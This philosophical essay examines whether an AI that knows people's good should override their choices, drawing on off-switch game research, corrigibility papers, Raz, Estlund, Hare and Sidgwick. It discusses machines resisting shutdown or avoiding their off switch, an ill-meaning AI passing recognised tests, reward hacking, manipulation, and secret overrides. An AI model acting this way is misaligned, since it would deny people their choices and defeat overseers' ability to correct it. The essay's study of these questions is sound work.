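*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can end a machine's deference. A machine is considering whether to book someone an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90 to her, so booking is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the machine should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. People mislead others about their preferences more often than that, and sometimes mislead themselves. For any error rate above zero, a machine that is confident enough will stop deferring.

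Neth also separates deferring from listening. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the machine would let her answer but would book the hotel whatever she said. An office could likewise hold a hearing for everyone whose plans it meant to block and then block them all, so being consulted is no evidence that one's decision counts.

In these models the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when each side knows something the other does not. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

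| Her system | Program for old version | Program for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks her but can't tell her which program it has, she does best by agreeing only when her system is new, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI should sometimes act alone, even though she makes no mistakes and knows something it needs.

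But if the AI could tell her which program it had, she would run only the programs that suit her system, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. If the AI can explain itself fully, this is a good argument for having it advise her and leave the decision to her. By the same theorem, if she tells the AI everything she knows, it no longer needs her to decide. And an AI that already observes everything she observes never needs to defer to her, even if there is much that neither of them knows. This condition requires less than omniscience, and for many everyday choices a system with access to her messages, accounts and calendar might come close to meeting it.

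Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often, so these seemingly obvious remedies can fail.

### A machine that has finished learning

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar machine over many rounds. In each round a person gives an order, and the machine either follows it or does something else. A machine that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. If it instead uses the orders to work out what the person wants and acts on its best estimate, it does at least as well on average, and better if she sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows her orders only when they are the best thing to do anyway. The worse she is at giving orders, the more the machine eventually gains by ignoring them, though it also learns more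 slowly from her.

So the people with the most to gain from the machine's disobedience are the ones whose choices it would override most often. All this assumes the machine has an accurate model of the person.

The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty. An uncertain machine may let people switch it off because they know something about its true goal that it does not. But it could also learn that by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and act on the result. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-invented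 the off-switch game.

The best-known reply is *Updated deference is not a strong argument*. It argues that if a machine has accurate beliefs and considers people's real preferences among the possibilities, it is right when it concludes that switching it off would be worse for people. On this view, the danger comes from starting with the wrong possibilities, not from finishing learning. In a comment on that post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that uncertainty might help for a while, but says the hard part remains designing a way of learning that eventually arrives at the right answer.

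The reply fails as a defence of liberty because it accepts the erosion argument's conclusion that a machine that knows people's good and aims at it has no need to defer to them. It uses that conclusion to answer the worry about a machine that refuses to be switched off. The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone could build a machine with that knowledge and aim.

Other researchers try to make machines defer for reasons that more knowledge would not remove. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that keeps a machine open to correction and shutdown without relying on uncertainty about preferences. The framework ranks the machine's goals in strict order, so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for changing any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept updates to that goal.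 If such methods work, a machine could know everything about the woman and still let her refuse Lisbon. But it would no longer follow an outcome-only rule, because it would defer even when it expected a worse result. Similarly, on Riley's reading of Mill, ordinary benefits cannot outweigh the right to choose.

It is also not obvious how far such deference should go. Different responses to a shutdown request may be desirable in different circumstances, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, and someone still has to decide which response suits which circumstances.

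### When the goal is wrong

So far we have assumed that the machine tries to do what people want. Hayek made the same assumption, without stating it, in his remark about omniscient men. David Henderson objected on Econlib that people without freedom would still be subject to government force, and that a government's knowledge gives it no reason to use that force to satisfy them. A commenter added that the trouble with governments was always that they didn't care what people wanted, not that they didn't know.

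That is too harsh as a general claim about governments, but Henderson's logic is sound. A machine's aim can go wrong in two ways. Its owners may want something other than the woman's good, as a bank might, or they may want her good but fail to build a machine that pursues it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small failure of the second kind can undermine the off-switch argument. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) A machine can choose a safe act worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the person's preferences that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky act is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ. It then expects the risky act to be worth either 2 or 54,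 so it takes that act whatever it learns about θ. An order to shut down doesn't change its choice, because it treats the order only as evidence about θ.

The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, more than the largest possible gain in the game. If the programmers instead build the machine to always stop when told, people can get an average of 0.9. But Carey also shows that the machine may then avoid situations where anyone could tell it to stop.

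Leaving something out of the AI's model can do similar damage. Suppose its model of the woman covers income, health and leisure but omits her wish to be her own boss. She keeps telling it to look for shop premises. If no weighting of those three things makes the order sensible, the AI will treat it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that machines whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had simply obeyed. Machines whose models included irrelevant factors erred towards obedience, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. So it is safer for a machine's model of what people want to include too much than too little.

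They also suggest a way for a machine to detect that its model is missing something. The machine obeys for a trial period and counts how often it can make sense of a first order. If it often cannot, its model is probably at fault, and it should keep obeying.

The omission matters more as the machine gets better at its job. Suppose the woman has opened the shop and an AI plans her 50 spare hours a week. It measures success by what extra work on the shop brings in, and it leaves out time with her friends. Suppose also that *x* hours of either shop work or time with friends are worth 10√*x* to her, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

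| Hours on the shop | Hours with friends | AI's measure | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 32 | 95 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 40 | 10 | 63 | 95 |
| 50 | 0 | 71 | 71 |

She begins with 10 hours on the shop. A weak planner that can move only 15 hours makes her better off, but a strong one that can move them all leaves her far worse off than at the start, even though its own measure rises at every step. The AI may know that she misses her friends, and may use that to get around her objections.

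Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). A person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine's goal includes only some of them. Their example is a system that recommends posts to readers. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of readers' engagement, the variety of what readers see, and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to maximise only the first two. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two the designers choose.

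By their theorem, the loss eventually exceeds any given size if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected thing must be able to get bad enough to cause a loss of that size. In the example, friendship cannot fall below zero hours, so the woman's loss stops at 29 points below her best week. The loss would be larger if she neglected something that could fall much further, such as her health.

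One remedy is for the machine to leave everything its goal doesn't mention unchanged. This works in the model, but a real machine would need some way to recognise everything it ought to leave alone. The other remedy is for people to keep changing the goal as they see the results. This requires the machine to be efficient, meaning that whenever it gives up some of one thing, it gets as much as it can of another. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not stop them from changing its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews a further proposal, which is to limit how powerfully a system can pursue its goal. In the table, that would mean stopping at the second row.

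In this model, people's ability to correct the machine protects them from a mistake in its goal, and if a better-informed machine has the same mistake, they need to correct it sooner. Someone who judges only by outcomes therefore has a reason to keep people in charge that doesn't depend on how well they choose.

### How less informed people could check

People who wanted to hand decisions over to an AI would first have to find out whether it knew what was good for them and whether it would pursue that.

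Some kinds of knowledge are much easier to check than to acquire. The woman could never have compared every flour supplier in the city, but if the AI finds a cheaper one, she can see the price. Other claims can be tested by waiting. If the AI forecasts the first-year takings of 300 shops and gets every one right, people can be 95 per cent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that its error rate on such forecasts is below about 1 per cent (three divided by the number of trials). But that record doesn't show whether the AI can tell which of two lives would suit her, and she can't live both to find out. People can therefore verify an AI's knowledge more easily in matters with quick, clear answers than in the large personal choices where they would lose most by being overridden.

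Good will is harder to check than knowledge, because a machine with some other aim may behave well while people are testing it. Suppose people think a machine is equally likely to be well-meaning or ill-meaning. A well-meaning machine passes every test, and an ill-meaning one has a 90% chance of passing each test. After 20 passes, the odds that the machine is well-meaning are 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8 to 1. But if an ill-meaning machine can recognise tests, it will pass them all, and the odds will still be 1 to 1 after a million passes. A better-informed machine is more likely to recognise a test, so its good behaviour under testing is weaker evidence of good will.

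A machine can also score well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list this as a recognised AI safety problem called reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in the goal its designers wrote.

Another commenter on *Updated deference is not a strong argument* asks why researchers who had a reliable way for a machine to learn human preferences would put it straight into a very powerful system. As well as testing the machine's behaviour, they could run the learning first and examine what it had learned. That would be an improvement if people could read the result and recognise mistakes in it. A description of the woman's good might run to millions of numbers, and even a readable one might leave out something she had never thought to mention. People could also use one AI to check another, but two systems that learned from the same data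 might miss the same mistakes, and people would need some reason to trust the checker.

Carey suggests designing a machine that stops when told as long as one small part of it works. Designers could then verify that part instead of relying on all of the machine's beliefs and goals to be correct. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, since a machine can accept every correction and still do no good on balance, or be beneficial and refuse correction. People might therefore be able to establish that a machine will let them refuse long before they can establish that it knows what is good for them. Even this is difficult, as Carey's machine that avoids its own off switch shows.

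### Whether knowing better gives anyone authority

Even if an AI passed every check people could devise, that would not settle whether they had to follow its instructions.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is fairly favorable to such an AI. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to work those reasons out themselves. The woman already has reason not to poison her customers. If a food inspector knows more than she does about how long stock keeps, she does better by following the inspector's rule than by guessing, and the inspector has authority over her on that subject. An AI that knew more about stock than the inspector would have a stronger claim to that authority.

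Raz made an exception for matters in which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible case. An AI's greater knowledge doesn't narrow this exception, because the exception never depended on people choosing well. If only outcomes matter, the exception is justified only where deciding for oneself improves the results. Raz could instead treat it as a limit on what counts as serving a person.

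In a later essay, Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Someone who obeys a ruler without a reliable way to tell good rulers from bad ones will benefit only by luck. On this view, an AI that was wise and benevolent but impossible to check would lack authority over most people, even though its directives would have served them.

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not by itself give someone authority over them. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are, even if some people do know better than others how to govern. Reasonable people would also disagree about whether an AI was an expert. Some might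 think the company that built it had proved its expertise, while others might have sensible doubts about the tests.

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) compares rule by the wise with paternalism towards individuals. He accepts that interfering with someone can be justified when they are incompetent enough and interference would prevent serious mistakes, as with young children. But he denies that a quite competent person loses her protection from interference merely because somebody else is more competent. She loses it only if her own competence falls below a threshold. Mill's best-judge argument needed such a threshold but could not provide one. Estlund bases his on a right that does not depend on who judges best, so she would remain above the threshold however much an AI improved.

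Estlund is less confident about politics. Laws affect everyone, so a voter's mistakes harm other people, and the right to run one's own life doesn't obviously cover those mistakes. In a democracy, any legal power one person has over another is mutual, and rule by experts would end that symmetry. Rule by an AI would end it more completely, since nobody would have any power over the AI. But Estlund thinks defenders of democracy still have to answer the argument that wiser rulers would produce much better and more just results, and he doesn't claim that the value of symmetry alone answers it. The case for letting an AI far better than any legislature make tax law might therefore be stronger than the case for letting it choose the woman's career.

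Raz and Estlund differ most over an AI that everyone could see was wise and well-meaning. Raz would grant it authority over a wide range of subjects, but Estlund would still ask why the woman, who is competent to run her own life, should have to obey it. If nobody can check the AI, she has a reason to refuse on either view.

### The revised knowledge-based argument

Mill and Hayek argued from what interferers do not know. Even if an AI knew it all, there would be an argument from what everybody else does not know:

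1. People may not be the best judges of their own good.
2. But they do not know that the AI knows their good, or that it aims at it.
3. If the AI lacks either, giving it the power to override them could do great harm and could remove their means of correcting it.
4. So they should keep the power to refuse until they can check.

How sure people need to be depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, leaving the woman to decide alone was worth 80, and having a well-informed AI override her was worth 90. Suppose that if the AI has the wrong goal, or is wrong about her good, the result is worth only 20. If *p* is the chance that the AI both knows and cares, override is better when

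90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 80,

so *p* must be more than about 86 per cent. If the bad case is a disaster worth −500, *p* must be above 98 per cent. Both figures assume that the AI cannot simply advise her. When advice works as well as it did in the earlier example, it is worth 93, and she does better to keep the power to refuse even if *p* is 100 per cent. The revised argument therefore lets people benefit from what an AI knows without their first having to settle whether to trust it with control.

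This argument is more modest than the ones it replaces. It does not show that the woman chooses well, or that she has a right to choose badly. It also applies only to powers that people have not yet handed over. They already hand over some, such as automatic braking, because the technology has a good record.

It would weaken as verification improved, one kind of decision at a time. People might become sure enough of an AI's advice on pensions decades before its advice on careers. Progress on knowledge alone would not be enough. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI knows her good and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that it aims at it, *p* is 64 per cent. Proving that it knows would raise *p* only to 80 per cent, which is still too low. Greater knowledge might even make matters worse, since a machine that pursues the wrong goal does more damage the more it knows. With reliable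 checks on both its knowledge and its aims, *p* could approach 100 per cent, and premise 2 would be false.

The revised argument is also addressed to people, not to the machine. An AI like the archangel imagined by the philosopher R. M. Hare, with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, would know its own merits even if nobody else could confirm them, so other people's doubts would not make it doubt itself. But Carey's machine with the wrong sign would be just as confident. If both machines act whenever they calculate that they should, both will override their human overseer, and she will not be able to tell from their confidence which one she is dealing with.

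## Whether outcome-only rules then permit overriding choice

Suppose people have checked an AI thoroughly enough to remove any reasonable doubt that it knows what is good for them and aims at it. The revised knowledge-based argument relied on people's doubts about the AI, so it would no longer protect the woman. Anyone who follows an outcome-only rule would then need another reason to leave her free.

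Consequentialists have long had a practical reason to respect rights. People who follow good general rules usually get better results than people who try to work out the best act each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains why. People often don't know what their acts will lead to, and finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes when they calculate, especially if biased or in a hurry. And if everyone calculated, people might fear that others would lie, steal or attack whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best.

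An AI that knows enough would avoid the ignorance, effort and mistakes that come with calculating outcomes. The remaining problem is the fear that people could not trust one another, and philosophers disagree about how serious it is. John Harsanyi argued that trust would break down if everyone decided what to do by calculating outcomes, and Peter Singer argued that it would not. The usual version of this worry also assumes that people favour themselves, which a well-disposed AI would not do.

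### Hare's archangel

In *Moral Conflicts*, R. M. Hare (1978) divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and they feel bad when they break them. Hare imagines hiding a woman in his luggage to get her out of East Germany. When the guards ask what is in it, he is certain he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

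At the critical level, a person sets these principles aside, considers everything about the situation, and looks for a judgement they could accept in the position of anyone involved. Hare argues that this leads to the same verdicts as judging each act by its total benefit. People need the intuitive level because they rarely have time for critical thinking, and because under pressure they "cook" it to suit themselves.

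Hare's archangel could do without intuitive principles, because it can take in the consequences of every option at once and has no weaknesses to distort its judgement. The "prole", at the other extreme, cannot think critically at all. Real people fall between the two, and Hare says that how much each of us should calculate depends on which we more closely resemble. People who overestimate themselves risk becoming "fallen archangels". But the AI in our example has passed every check, so a high estimate of its abilities is justified.

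Hare compares a good principle to the habit of wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce injuries in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase them in 5 per cent, for instance by trapping a driver in a burning car, it makes sense to wear one every time, because nobody knows beforehand which kind of collision they will have.

Suppose that leaving people alone is best in 95 cases out of 100. An official who always leaves them alone makes 5 mistakes. If he tries to pick out the exceptions, he might find 4 of the 5 but also interfere in 10 cases where he shouldn't, which makes 11 mistakes. An AI that finds all 5 exceptions and interferes wrongly once makes 1 mistake. So the official should keep the rule of always leaving people alone, but the AI should drop it.

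The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes two kinds of utility. A principle's observance utility is the good that comes of acting on it, and its acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes of intending to. A principle that allows adultery only when a marriage is ending anyway might do more good than a flat ban if people really followed it. But a Don Juan will persuade himself that every marriage is ending, so it may be better for people to accept the ban. "Override people only when it helps them" is a bad principle for officials to accept because they can similarly persuade themselves that overriding people helps. An AI free of ignorance and self-deception would apply the principle correctly, so the principle's observance and acceptance utility would differ only through its effects on other people.

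An archangel would have to find a judgement that it could accept in the woman's position, so it would count both her wish to run a shop and her wish not to be stopped. But it would give her no extra say on the grounds that the life is hers. The encyclopedia considers weighting preferences by how long people hold them as well as by how strong they are. Her preferences today would have no priority over her later ones, so if she would be glad of the shop for two years and then spend eight wishing she had kept her job, the eight years would outweigh the two.

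Designers could instead build an AI that thinks more like decent people do, with a firm reluctance to override anyone. Bernard Williams doubted that even people can combine Hare's two levels. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he objected that moral responses "constitute a way of seeing the situation", and that a person cannot keep seeing it that way while regarding those responses as mere means to satisfying preferences. Designers might make the AI's reluctance last, but an AI that understood the purpose of its reluctance would also know exactly when the reluctance failed to serve that purpose. Under an outcome-only rule, the designers would need some reason to make the AI hold back in those cases too.

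### Rules that everyone can accept

Rule consequentialists think they have such a reason. On the fullest version of their view, an act is wrong if and only if it breaks rules that are justified by their consequences. They choose the rules by comparing what would happen if people in general accepted each possible code. Their view judges acts by the code rather than by each act's own results, so it is not strictly an outcome-only rule. An AI that followed it might leave the woman alone even when it knew that overriding her choice would lead to a better outcome.

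If rules matter because of their results, it seems odd to keep one when breaking it would have better results. J. J. C. Smart called doing so rule worship. A human can reply that people seldom know when breaking a rule would be better, but a sufficiently well-informed AI could not use that defense.

The best code also might not protect her. It might forbid anyone to override a competent adult except an AI that has been shown to know what is good for her and to aim at it. Hare points out that if rules can be as specific as we like, judging acts by rules comes to the same thing as judging each act separately. A code therefore protects liberty only if something keeps its rules general.

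For human beings, a simple code of rules can be better than a more complicated one because it is easier to teach. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple code is worth *n* once people accept it and a more complicated one is worth *n* + 5. Teaching them reduces those values by 1 and 7, so the simple code is better overall, at *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2. But an AI might not need years of upbringing to learn a complicated code, and people could learn a one-line exception for AI quite easily.

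If two codes are expected to produce equally good results, rule consequentialists can choose the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unexpected effects and most of these seem to be bad. Conventional morality gives competent adults a good deal of protection, so this choice favours liberty, but only when the expected results are equal.

Rule consequentialism adds the important requirement that the code suit the people living under it as well as the AI applying it. The encyclopedia quotes Shelly Kagan's suggestion that thinking about a set of rules might reassure people and so make them happier, whatever the rules lead anyone to do.

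### Living under an AI that may step in

Suppose the woman makes 100 significant choices over several years, and the AI correctly sees that overriding 5 of them would help her by 10 points each, a total gain of 50. But she doesn't know beforehand which 5 it will override. If this uncertainty leaves her 0.6 points worse off on every choice, because she worries or hesitates to commit herself, she loses 60 points in total.

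| Policy | Gain from overrides | Loss of security | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override whenever it helps | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override only on a short published list of grounds | 20 | 5 | 15 |

An AI that considered each override separately could easily miss this, because each one gains 10 and barely affects how secure she feels, yet all five together leave her worse off than a ban would. A wise AI would notice that her sense of security depends on its policy and would publicly commit to a better one. An outcome-only rule can therefore support a right against interference even if the interferer never makes mistakes.

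The loss could take several forms. If the AI might block the lease on the day she signs it, she will hesitate to give notice at work, and her sister will hesitate to promise a loan. She may also stop telling the AI about her plans. In the earlier example, the AI had to be right more than 85 per cent of the time for override to be worthwhile, and if enough people hid things from it, its accuracy could fall below that. (An AI that could already see everything would not have this problem.)

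These drawbacks do not justify banning override altogether. If uncertainty made the woman worse off by less than 0.5 on each choice, overriding her whenever it helped would be better than never overriding her. Some people might feel safer knowing the AI would stop them from ruining themselves. The AI could also reduce the uncertainty by telling her early what it would block. As the last row of the table shows, a short published list of choices the AI would override might do better than a ban on override, because it would prevent some of the worst mistakes without leaving her uncertain.

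But a list that people can understand will leave out much of what the AI knows. Its advantage is that it can tell when a lease is a bad idea for one woman, even though a similar lease would suit her neighbour. The more it uses that advantage, the harder it is for people who know less to predict what it will do. Under an outcome-only rule, this is a lasting reason to limit override to cases that people can foresee, even though an AI with more discretion would choose better.

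### Sidgwick and secret exceptions

If security depends on what people believe, an AI could promise never to override anyone's choices and then override them secretly. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, accepted that on utilitarian principles it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. He also thought these principles might exempt people with "exceptional qualities of intellect, temperament, or character" from ordinary rules. He was thinking of humans, but the AI would qualify for this exemption more easily than any of them.

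He saw that this doctrine would do harm if it became widely known, so he concluded that utilitarians should keep it secret too, which he admitted was paradoxical. Williams called it Government House utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. The name suggests an elite that knows the real reasons for the rules and governs people who don't. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, traced the problem to the gap between the impartial standpoint from which a utilitarian justifies people's dispositions and the standpoint of the people who have them. The gap could be much wider between an AI and people than between a governor and his subjects, who could at least learn his theory and argue with him.

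de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. They think consequentialism does imply that secret acts are sometimes right, and that accepting this helps to explain why we should be consequentialists even while we disapprove of some of what follows. Kant, John Rawls and the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker all held views of morality that conflict with this. I think de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right about what consequentialism implies, since a rule that counts only results can object to secrecy only when secrecy has bad results. But some readers will take that as a reason to reject the rule.

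Sidgwick thought that such cases would be rare. A secret exception is safe only if few others make it, as one traveller can cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. People who think alike cannot count on this, because each must expect the others to reason the same way. An AI that runs as many copies has the same problem, and it is a serious one. If a million copies each override one person in secret, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery, people will discover about 100 cases. After that, nobody would believe the promise. If the AI could make discovery practically impossible, this problem would disappear. People's only protection from secret override under an outcome-only rule would then be the weight the rule gives to the loss of the choice itself.

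### The value of choosing for its own sake

Choosing may be part of a good life as well as a means to one, as objective-list theories that include autonomy hold. If the woman is better off for having chosen her own work, an outcome-only rule has to count that benefit, and an AI that overrides her choice removes some of the good it is trying to produce.

In the earlier example, leaving her to choose alone was worth 80 and overriding her was worth 90. The value of choosing would therefore have to be more than 10, or 12.5 per cent of that 80, to rule out overriding her.

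Economists have tried to measure the value people place on making their own decisions. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) asked participants to state the terms on which they would just be willing to hand a decision to somebody else. The experimenters then turned keeping the decision and handing it over into two plain lotteries with the same payments and chances, and asked what each lottery was worth. Someone who cared only about money would value the two equally, because the stated terms had already made them indifferent between the options. Most participants valued the lottery that matched handing over the decision more highly, by about 17 per cent on average, which means they had been giving up that much to keep the decision.

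Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their stated beliefs about who would get it right, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.

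Only some of these figures are large enough to block the override in the example, which requires the value of choosing to exceed 10. Seventeen per cent of 80 is 13.6, which is enough. Giving up 8 per cent of the 90 that override offers is worth 7.2, which is too little, but giving up 15 per cent is worth 13.5, which is enough. This comparison may also count her dislike of losing the choice twice, because the 90 already includes a deduction of 5 for resentment and enforcement. If that dislike accounts for the whole deduction, the value of choosing has to exceed 15, and even 13.6 is too little.

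Higher stakes also favour override. If choosing is worth 13.6 regardless of the stakes, override becomes better once a good choice is worth more than 124, compared with 100 in the example. If the value of choosing grows in proportion to the stakes, that threshold rises to about 357. The defence is weakest for the people who choose worst, since a person who is right only 60 per cent of the time would need to value choosing at more than 30, half of what her own choices are worth, for override to be worse.

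The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from decisions that involved small sums of money and were shared with other people. Experiments with algorithms suggest that people may settle for very little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) gave participants the option of using an imperfect statistical model to make forecasts. Participants were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its answers even slightly, and they did not seem to care much how large the permitted adjustments were.

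An AI could take advantage of this by choosing the woman's career and letting her pick the city, and it might find her nearly as content as if she had chosen both. If choosing is valuable because it makes people feel in control, a small concession like this might preserve most of that value, and undetected manipulation might preserve all of it, but neither would do so if the value lies in actually directing one's life. The experiments cannot settle which it is, because they measure how much people will pay to choose, not why choosing is valuable.

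Under an outcome-only rule, other considerations can outweigh even a large value placed on choosing for oneself, as Turner holds of the value Mill put on individuality. The AI also has to estimate that value, and it may be wrong. If choosing is worth 12 to a person and the AI puts it at 8, the AI will wrongly override her whenever it expects a benefit between 8 and 12. Her protest counts only as more evidence for the AI to weigh. And if people who grow up with such an AI come to care less about choosing, the AI may override them more often under the same rule.

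### Authority that does not depend on judging well

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise an AI to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Under an outcome-only rule, that difference matters only if it affects the results, though many philosophers think it matters in itself.

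Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared a person to a sovereign state. A country that governs itself badly does not lose its right to independence because a neighbour would govern it better, and even a small, helpful invasion violates its sovereignty. Feinberg thought that competent adults have a similar authority over their own lives. On this view, the AI's calculation that the woman would gain 10 points is the wrong kind of reason for overriding her, because the decision belongs to her.

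Feinberg allowed people to stop someone whose choice was not voluntary enough, for example because she did not know what she was doing. An AI could therefore prevent the woman from signing a lease she had misread. If she still wanted to sign once she understood it, the AI would have to let her.

Seana Shiffrin (2000), in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation*, argues that paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. A paternalist substitutes their own judgement or agency for someone else's, in a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they think their own is superior. Shiffrin regards this as an insult to the person's agency. An AI that really does judge better can still insult people in this way. A man may be right that he would choose his friend's career better than she will, but he still insults her if he sends in the application himself,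 even if she never finds out. The insult lies in acting on his belief within her domain, so the truth of the belief does not excuse him.

Consequentialists' best reply comes from Hare, and it is stronger than the reply that insults hurt people's feelings. He thought that a good upbringing gives people firm moral intuitions because those intuitions work well in common cases, and that their firmness is therefore poor evidence about very unusual cases. Throughout history, the people who wanted to run others' lives have been ignorant, self-interested or both. We would therefore expect sensible people to teach their children a strong sense that nobody may do so, whether or not personal sovereignty has any deeper basis. We would still feel this strongly when faced with an AI that was neither ignorant nor self-interested.

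That answer explains why people might believe in personal sovereignty even if it had no deeper basis, but it does not show that the belief is false. Consequentialists also rely on convictions that upbringing could explain, such as the conviction that everyone's welfare counts equally. If usefulness discredits one moral conviction, it should cast some doubt on the others. But the answer does raise a problem for Feinberg's comparison. Many people think a state's sovereignty can be overridden when intervention is the only way to prevent a massacre, so they already let results count against sovereignty.

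### The choice that remains

A consequentialist could accept overriding people's choices in some cases. Those cases would be fewer than the erosion argument suggests, because advice would have to fail, the gain would have to exceed the value of choosing, and people would have to be able to foresee the interference without losing more in security than they gained. Someone who is about to lose all her savings to a fraud and cannot believe any warning might qualify. A consequentialist can say that it would be cruel to let her lose them for the sake of a principle. A rule that requires only good enough results, not the best, would free the AI from any duty to override her choice but might still permit the AI to do so.

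Another possibility is to build liberty more firmly into the account of what is good, for instance by counting every override as a serious loss whether or not the person minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a consequentialist who adds rights to the list of goods in this way presupposes their importance without explaining it. And if freedom is a good to maximise, the AI may have reason to take away one choice to preserve others. It could stop the woman from signing a lease because the resulting debt would deprive her of three later choices that mattered just as much, and giving freedom more weight would strengthen the case for stopping her.

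To rule that out, a person's refusal has to limit what others may do to her, and not only count as something to promote. That means giving up outcome-only rules, though outcomes can still matter, since one could hold that a refusal is decisive unless respecting it would lead to catastrophe. Anyone who accepts this also accepts that people will sometimes be worse off than they had to be. In the example, the loss is 10 points when the woman chooses alone and 30 for someone who is right only 60 per cent of the time. There is no loss from respecting her refusal when advice works as well as it did earlier.
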